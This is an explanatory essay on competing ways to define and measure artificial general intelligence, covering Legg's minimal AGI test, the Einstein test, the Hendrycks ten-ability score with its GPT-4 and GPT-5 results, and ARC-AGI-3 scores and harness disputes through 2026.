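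There is a case for having an outside body settle these details. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be good, but the public has reason to want someone else to check it.

### Generality in degrees

The levels grade performance finely, but a system's generality is either narrow or general. A program that plays only Go is narrow, and so is one that plays Go, chess and thirty other board games. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone who wants to forecast a system's impact needs to know the degree. They propose six grades:

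- G.0: the system cannot perform a task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the ability even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
- G.4: it works successfully in the majority of human mental domains.
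- G.5: it can do every human mental task in every domain.

They rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. Genewein and colleagues call current models "not yet general enough", by which they seem to mean that the models have not reached G.4.

The grades do not specify how well a system must do in each domain, because "successfully" could mean anything from passably to expertly. The scale therefore works best alongside the percentiles. A system might be at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in a handful of domains and at the 50th in most, and a single label would leave out one of those facts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not list the domains either, so "the majority" of domains is about as hard to check as "most" tasks.

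### Ten cognitive faculties

In March 2026 the lab went some way toward a real test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human thinking into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
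- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, also scores ten abilities, but takes its list from a theory behind human intelligence tests.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis and want studies of how each faculty relates to practical work.

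Google DeepMind's researchers propose measuring a system in three stages. In the first, testers give it many tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should be private so that the answers can't leak into training data. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have finished secondary school or the equivalent. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile.

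Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes the full range of human ability. They don't call any of the three "AGI", though the second seems the natural candidate.

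That profile is easier to achieve than Competent AGI in one respect. On medical knowledge, for example, which is part of the memory faculty, a system has to beat the median adult in the sample rather than the median doctor.

In another respect the profile is demanding, because few people would meet it. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, which raises the share, but even with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be only one in eleven.

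Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. But if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the result no longer reflects its memory. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fair, though the test still measures the ability to search.

Nobody can yet run the full procedure, because good tests are missing for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post on Google's blog, and launched a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the missing tests. The framework paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so it adds a method but no new assessment of current AI.

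### Minimal AGI and Legg's two-stage test

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg set out his own scale, which is simpler than the one he helped write in 2023. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do. "Full AGI" can achieve everything that human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence is somewhere beyond full AGI, and Legg said that every definition of it he had tried had significant problems.

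He chose the lower bar by ruling out the alternatives. A system below it would fail at things we expect almost anyone to be able to do. Many people would fail a much higher bar, even though we think of people as having general intelligence.

Legg had once tried to do without a human standard. With the computer scientist Marcus Hutter he defined a universal measure of intelligence, which in its usual form is

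$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and the sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute $K$ in general, and its value depends on which computer runs the program. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg explained that the formula leaves this choice of computer open, and that the choice changes the weight of every task. He thought some reference point was necessary, and that the most natural one was human intelligence in a human-like environment.

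Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. In the first, the system takes a broad set of tests, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know typical human performance. A system that fails any of them is not a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two looking for something else that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system and use any method it likes. If it finds one such task, the system fails. If the team finds nothing after months of searching, Legg would say that for most practical purposes minimal AGI has arrived.

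To pass, therefore, a system must pass every test and the search must find nothing. This is stricter than the "very high percentage" in the 2023 paper, but the tasks are easier because the system is compared with typical people instead of skilled ones. A system that could do the work of nearly every profession at the median level but could not count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram might be a Competent AGI, but it would not be a minimal AGI.

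A search that finds no failures is evidence that failures are rare. Suppose the team tried 2,000 tasks, chosen at random from everything people can typically do, and the system completed them all. The team could then be about 95% confident that the system fails on no more than 0.15% of such tasks. A team that aims at likely weak points should find failures faster than random sampling would, but the result depends on how skilled the team is. Legg does not specify who would choose its members, or whether a developer could fix each failure and try again the next day.

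The rule against any failure also needs to allow for slips. A person who gets easy tasks right 99.9% of the time would complete 5,000 of them without a mistake about once in 150 attempts. Legg presumably means that the system must be able to do each task, not that it must never slip, but then testers need a rule for telling a slip from an inability. They also need a number for "typically", because a task that 95% of adults can do clearly qualifies, but one that 55% can do is open to argument.

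In December 2025, Legg thought that AI still did several ordinary things poorly. It was poor at learning new skills over a long period, the way people do in a new job. It could recognize two cars in a picture but had trouble telling which was larger when the larger one was farther away. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these weaknesses.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarizes Legg's forecast at the time as even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, which suggests he did not think any existing system already qualified as minimal AGI.

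### Hassabis's standard and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and leads Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for something close to Legg's full AGI. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, or in 2028 or 2029. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's older estimate would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033. The two founders define AGI differently and also seem to disagree about the pace of progress.

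Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915.

One strength of the test is its cutoff, which removes the answer from the training text. Models usually learn from text that already contains the answers to most questions we can ask them. Another strength is that the result can be checked. General relativity accounts for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured in the nineteenth century and Newton's theory could not explain, so a judge could tell a correct theory from one that only sounds impressive.

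But a test that only a genius could pass measures depth and originality in one field, not generality. Nearly everyone alive would fail it, including most physicists, so failure can't show that a system lacks the general intelligence that ordinary people have. Passing doesn't show that a system has it either. Developers might build a narrow system that derives general relativity, as they did for grandmaster-level chess, and that system might be unable to plan a holiday or learn a card game. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this more than a theoretical worry, because Genewein and colleagues know of such results and still do not consider current models general enough.

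The test makes more sense as one of very many requirements for full AGI. Under Hassabis's standard, AGI must cover everything human minds have done, so a system that couldn't do what Einstein did would fall short. Legg says on the Google DeepMind podcast that a machine that can do what people typically do may still lack whatever it takes to produce a Mozart or an Einstein. A developer who wanted to claim full AGI would need evidence that its system has both typical and exceptional human abilities.

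Running the test fairly would be difficult. The developers would have to remove every later text, including modern introductions to old books. They would also have to decide how much to tell the system about the problem. Einstein chose to work on gravity himself, and he had already seen that gravity and acceleration are closely connected. Asking the system for a theory of gravity based on curved space would reveal much of the answer.

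A failure would also be hard to interpret. The text that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what a modern model trains on, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from. The same design trained on today's data might be excellent at physics.

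## The ten-ability score based on human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten abilities, with a total of 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%. Google DeepMind's researchers published their list of ten faculties later, in 2026, without scores for any real system.

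### The theory behind IQ tests

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which takes its name from three psychologists and underlies nearly all major IQ tests. Its evidence comes from how people differ. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of history, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The statistical method, factor analysis, treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities:

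$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, and $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$ are that person's levels of $k$ hidden abilities. The weights $\lambda$ show how much the test depends on each ability, and $e_{ij}$ covers luck and anything peculiar to the test. Researchers see only the scores, and they estimate the weights from the correlations between tests.

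The theory arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow ones, such as memory for word lists, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a well-known version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-authored the AGI definition. Some of the 16 concern smell, touch and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out.

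*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about "general intelligence" without using the literature on human intelligence testing. One advantage of using it, Aguilera Briones notes, is that the theory fixes the list of abilities in advance, so a developer cannot pass by picking the ones at which its system excels.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each ability is worth ten points.

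| Ability | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in American college-level exams for high school students | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Answer questions about a long document, write an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a grid of shapes, plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
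| Working memory | Reverse a list, follow a three-hour film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story or a face days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Fold a shape mentally, draw a labeled diagram | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, copy text, move a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
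| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight because they did not know which matter most in a machine. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other mental tasks, but they did not give reasoning extra weight because the same may not hold for AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Each ability has several parts, worth one to six points each. Many of the tests are pass or fail, so GPT-5 got no credit for some large improvements. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, OpenAI's scores rose from 43.8% with GPT-4o to 70.8% with GPT-5. The pass mark is 80%, and people average 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of keeping track of locations, GPT-5 scored 59.7% and needed more than 90%. On a set of obscure factual questions, it made up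 answers more than 30% of the time, and the limit was 5%.

GPT-5 lost 43 points, and a large share of them seem to come from handling images and sound poorly or slowly. This weakness accounts for six points lost for vision, four for hearing and six for working memory, where GPT-5 had full marks for text. It probably also explains most of the points lost for speed, and apparently two points lost for reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott found that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on the grids of shapes when they get a description in words instead of the picture. The score therefore counts perception several times, although its equal weights were meant to avoid favoring any ability.

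### Memory and the use of tools

The memory storage tests require a system to learn something new and remember it later. Testers might introduce it to several faces and names, a 3,000-word story, a phone number and an invented cipher. After "48 hours' worth of experiences", they start a new session, turn off external tools and ask questions. Other tests wait a week and check whether the system still follows a user's preferences without being reminded, such as a preference for the Oxford comma in all writing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part because such models stop learning when their training ends.

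Developers have ways around this. A model can read a very long text at once, so a user can paste in a project's whole history at the start of each session. A model that misremembers facts can look them up on the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give them no credit in the memory tests. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and stops working when a job involves weeks of accumulated detail. Search helps with public facts, but it can't replace learning how a particular client likes things done.

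These are good reasons to doubt the workarounds of 2025, but weaker reasons to exclude all workarounds permanently, because they concern cost and scale, which engineers can improve. 吴 points out that AI products never run as bare models, and that memory, tools and surrounding software may all be part of the intelligent system. Suppose a system kept its own notes, consulted them in each new session and passed every memory test. Denying it the points would mean judging how it remembers, when the definition is supposed to measure what it can do. The rule against external tools leaves unclear whether a built-in notebook is external. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that real long-term memory could take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, but they do not say it must.

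### Ninety percent with amnesia

Each ability counts for 10% of the total, so a system with full marks in nine abilities and none for memory storage scores 90%, even though it would forget each day's work by the next morning. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything between sessions, whatever its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same 90% example and say that people should report all ten scores because the total can hide a crippling weakness.

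A geometric mean or a minimum would bring the weakness into the total.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Full marks except for memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% in every ability | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The third row shows Fourati's simulation of GPT-5 passing a single one-point memory test, such as recalling short passages and phone numbers. Its geometric mean would go from 0 to 49%, while its average would rise by one point. Fourati simulated this case to show how much fixing one weakness could matter, but it also shows that the geometric mean is too sensitive to small changes near zero. Fourati got 16% for GPT-5 only by replacing the zero with a tiny number, and the same substitution would give the system with nine perfect abilities 25%.

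He prefers a compromise that averages the scores from all the rules between the harmonic and the arithmetic mean, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. In support, he notes that 24% is much closer to GPT-5's 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, than the plain average is. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, so there is no reason they should match.

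When Fourati also applied the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%. Its hearing score fell from 60% to almost zero because it failed the parts on rhythm, music and the sounds within words. GPT-5 could still transcribe speech in a noisy room as well as a person, so a near-zero score for hearing seems at least as misleading as the average.

Results under strict rules also depend on how the theory divides abilities. McGrew's older list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count two. If they had counted only one, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for that ability and had no zeros. Its average over nine abilities would have been 61%, close to the published figure, but its geometric mean would have been 54% instead of 0.

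The choice of rule makes no difference at 100%, though. An average of ten scores can reach 100% only if all ten do, so the system with amnesia is not AGI under any of these rules. The dispute is about what a lower score, such as 57%, means. Reading it as "57% of the way to AGI" is misleading, because the missing points could take one year or twenty to gain, depending on which ones they are.

### Do human abilities fit a machine?

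The framework assumes that the abilities psychologists found by comparing people are also the right ones to measure in a machine. GPT-5's profile gives some reason to doubt this. A person who had never been able to store a memory could not know any history. GPT-5 gets nearly full marks for general knowledge and none for memory storage, because it acquired its knowledge in training and cannot add to it afterwards. Similarly, psychologists use the puzzles with grids of shapes to measure reasoning, but a machine can follow the logic well and still fail them because it misreads the picture.

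So, as with the bar exam, we can infer less from a machine's high score on one test than from a person's. Nobody has shown that the weights $\lambda$ in the formula would be the same if the test-takers were AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which the abilities of AI models do rise together, closely following the computing power used in training. That could simply mean that bigger models are better at most things.

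If abilities that go together in people vary independently in machines, testers have more reason to check each one separately, as the framework does. Hendrycks and colleagues still treat the ten abilities as connected. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its overall power, and many of their tests need several abilities at once. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. On this view, the theory supplies a checklist of human abilities that is useful even if machines are organized quite differently.

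The harder problem is that the checklist might be missing some abilities. Factor analysis can find an ability only if people differ in it. If every healthy adult does something about equally well, their scores barely vary and the ability doesn't show up in the correlations, yet a machine could lack it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, gives a possible example of this. It describes a language model that made a change at the writer's request and, when then asked whether the change was a good idea, answered, more or less, "absolutely not". The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. Most people would have raised the objection before starting. None of the ten abilities clearly covers doing so, although a few of the tests, such as those for common sense, come close.

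### Which gaps have closed since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other test results give some idea of how GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, would score.

Astra's strongest results would add little to its score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's near-perfect result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would earn no extra points. The scale only goes up to the level of a well-educated adult, so it does not measure most of the progress in mathematics that made news in 2026.

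The gap in adaptation has probably closed. GPT-5 scored zero on this part of reasoning, which is tested by sorting cards according to an unstated rule that changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues name ARC-AGI-3 as a related challenge. AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of that benchmark's levels. Closing this gap adds one point to the score. Astra's 72.6% on a test of computer use also suggests better vision, but it is unclear how many of the separate pass marks for vision and speed Astra would meet.

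Long-term memory still looks like a gap. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation in unfamiliar environments and then discards it, so nothing builds up from one task to the next. The software that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score preserved its reasoning between requests during the test, which is much less than remembering a face for two days. Astra would probably score above 57%, perhaps well above, but no more than 90% unless its memory has improved.

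Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. In October 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half of the memory storage points even if it were perfect at everything else. Gary Marcus, another co-author, answered the AGI claims of September 2026 with a different list of tasks.

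### What a score of 100% would require

To justify a score of 100%, testers would have to show that a system meets the standard for every part of all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat passing most of the named benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient, and want testers to reword questions and write new ones in case the system has seen the originals. This matters for some of their own examples, such as a film question that asks who took credit for levitating a character in *Wicked*. A model that had read a plot summary could answer it without watching anything.

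There is no official examiner. Anyone can run the tests and publish a score, and others can decide whether the grading was fair. AI companies therefore don't control the verdict, but two honest graders could disagree about whether a voice sounds natural or a drawing is good enough. Because the threshold is 100%, a disagreement over a single point could change the verdict.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for finding rules in grids of shapes require a score at the 90th percentile. One memory test requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days, which few adults could manage without practice. Another point is awarded for generating short videos, which no one can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and they report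 no score for any actual person. The standard is looser in other places. For example, full marks for science require only two of physics, chemistry and biology, so an AGI could be very poor at biology.

The tests leave out specialized professional knowledge, which is much of what employers pay for, so a system with full marks might know no tax law. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded this knowledge deliberately. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they say that their score does not directly predict automation. A company could therefore automate a great deal of office work with a system that falls short of AGI by this definition because it fails a test of rhythm.

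Aguilera Briones also points out that the definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system might pass every test one question at a time and still be unable to run a project for a month.

The tests are also in English and lean toward American culture. They require no body, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but gives half the total weight to sensory and motor skill. A system with full marks for every mental ability but no body would therefore score 50%.

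## ARC-AGI and the ability to learn new tasks

Most proposed tests of AGI measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued for measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. He published a set of puzzles with the paper. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, played a large part in the AGI claims of September 2026.

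### Why skill is not enough

Chollet argues that developers can make a program good at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or building in enough knowledge by hand. Its score then mostly reflects the data and the programmers' work. People who play chess well had to learn it, using a general intelligence that they could have used to learn something else. A chess program doesn't need general intelligence to play well, and in Chollet's view the intelligence behind it belongs to the researchers who wrote it. Skill at a task therefore demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

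He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The full definition is long, but at its core is a ratio, averaged over many tasks:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average of}\;\; \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. If two programs reach the same skill level at an unfamiliar card game, one after 40 games and the other after 40 million, the program that needed 40 is far more intelligent by this measure. The difference would be smaller if its developers had built in card-game strategy.

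*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. This doubt seems reasonable, since a judge who is slow to learn new software may still be very intelligent about the law. Chollet himself accepts that performance is the right measure when people only want the system to do a particular task. An employer who needs correct accounts, for example, has no reason to care how efficiently the machine learned accounting. Learning matters when the system has to deal with situations its developers didn't plan for.

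### A measure with no human pass mark

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) had already tried to define intelligence for any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program. Its universal measure, which Legg later said needed a human reference point, adds up the agent's expected rewards across all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit program. The agent has to learn what earns a reward, so a slow learner scores lower.

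Legg and Hutter deliberately defined their measure of intelligence without reference to humans. An IQ score only shows where someone stands within a group, and they expected technology to keep changing the population of machines, with some outperforming others by many orders of magnitude. Their measure gives an absolute score between 0 and 1, and no point on that scale is defined as human-level. To add a pass mark, someone would have to work out a person's score.

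Nobody can compute this sum exactly, for a person or any other agent, because it has infinitely many terms and its weights depend on finding the shortest program for each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance.

Chollet's definition relies on the same branch of mathematics, so it has the same problem, but it treats built-in knowledge differently. If designers gave an agent good strategies for thousands of simple environments, the agent would score higher under Legg and Hutter's formula but lower under Chollet's, which counts those strategies as priors.

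### From colored grids to games without instructions

Chollet's practical substitute for his formula was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of the original tasks, every input is a 3-by-3 grid with some colored cells, and every output is a 9-by-9 grid made up of nine blocks, one for each input cell. If the cell is colored, its block contains a copy of the whole input grid. Otherwise, the block is black.

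The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and basic geometry, and no language or facts. Chollet designed them this way to try to give people and machines the same priors. Each task also has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help.

As with other skills, models may do well on ARC puzzles because of extensive training rather than an ability to learn new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code, yet in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The foundation suspects that leading models had trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, whether or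 not their developers intended it.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do, which cells the player controls or how to win. The games are designed to test both working out what the task is and solving it. Legg and Hutter had noted that an animal's test score also mixes these two abilities, because testers can't explain a goal to an animal.

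One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which Astra could write code while playing it. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added combat rules, a model of how the patrols moved, and a tool that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

### Scoring actions against people

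The score depends on how many actions a player takes on first meeting a game. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that completes the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 40%.

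The baseline comes from ten members of the public per game. For each level, it is the upper median number of actions among only those who completed the level, for example the third best of five. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but it based the estimate on ARC Prize's own logs. If the estimate is about right, a model that scores 60% on the harder private games is probably doing better than most people would.

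Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn the games, but it cost roughly 20 times as much per game.

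### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. The table combines scores published by ARC Prize, including those in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, with later figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the organization's annual results. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal software, while the adapted harness uses features that each company built for its own model.

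| Date | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

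The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, while Faisal reports 81.2%. Either score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the same harness. ARC Prize lists 97.7% without naming the harness, but a score that high presumably comes from the adapted one.

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% came from a different harness. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still remarkable.

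Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. With the adapted harness, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average.

### What the adapted harness preserves

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. The model reasons privately before each move, and ARC Prize's software discarded that reasoning right after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

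OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's adapted harness for Astra also does both.

The two changes may not be equally important. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. If that setting turns off private reasoning, there was hardly any reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from how the harness handled the rest of the history.

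### Should the test judge the model or the whole system?

OpenAI, like Burnell and colleagues, argues for judging the system people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. Human testers also kept their train of thought between moves, so discarding the model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair. The adapted harness adds no hints about the games.

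According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that the standard harness keeps the comparison fair because it is a single setup without company-specific features. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward, so a model that recorded the right information would lose less. Outsiders cannot read the private reasoning that the adapted harness preserves, which makes it harder to study how the system succeeded.

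The foundation's strongest evidence comes from a different kind of harness, which researchers at Duke University designed for a few of the public games. In one version of a game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained human insight that helped in some games but not others, and Chollet had warned about this kind of skill, which comes from developers rather than from the system itself.

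*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much engineering can raise a score. Frieder built a system around a compressed open-source model and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together. The competition uses a different set of games, so his score is not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%, and the higher number does not show that his model is more generally intelligent.

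To decide whether AGI exists, it seems right to judge the whole system, as long as its software is general and nobody has fitted it to the test. Preserved reasoning meets that condition, but the Duke harness does not. The standard score is more useful for comparing models, and the gap between the two scores shows how much a model depends on software to keep its memory.

There is also a dispute about what the low scores measured. People see a picture, while the models receive each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, decides success on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the March 2026 scores were a weaker measure of learning than they seemed. The foundation replies that Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game while reading frames in the same format, so it could perceive at least that game well enough.

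### When nobody can find an easy task that AI fails

Chollet proposed a broader criterion in a December 2024 post about the results of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as the design aim of the whole ARC-AGI series.

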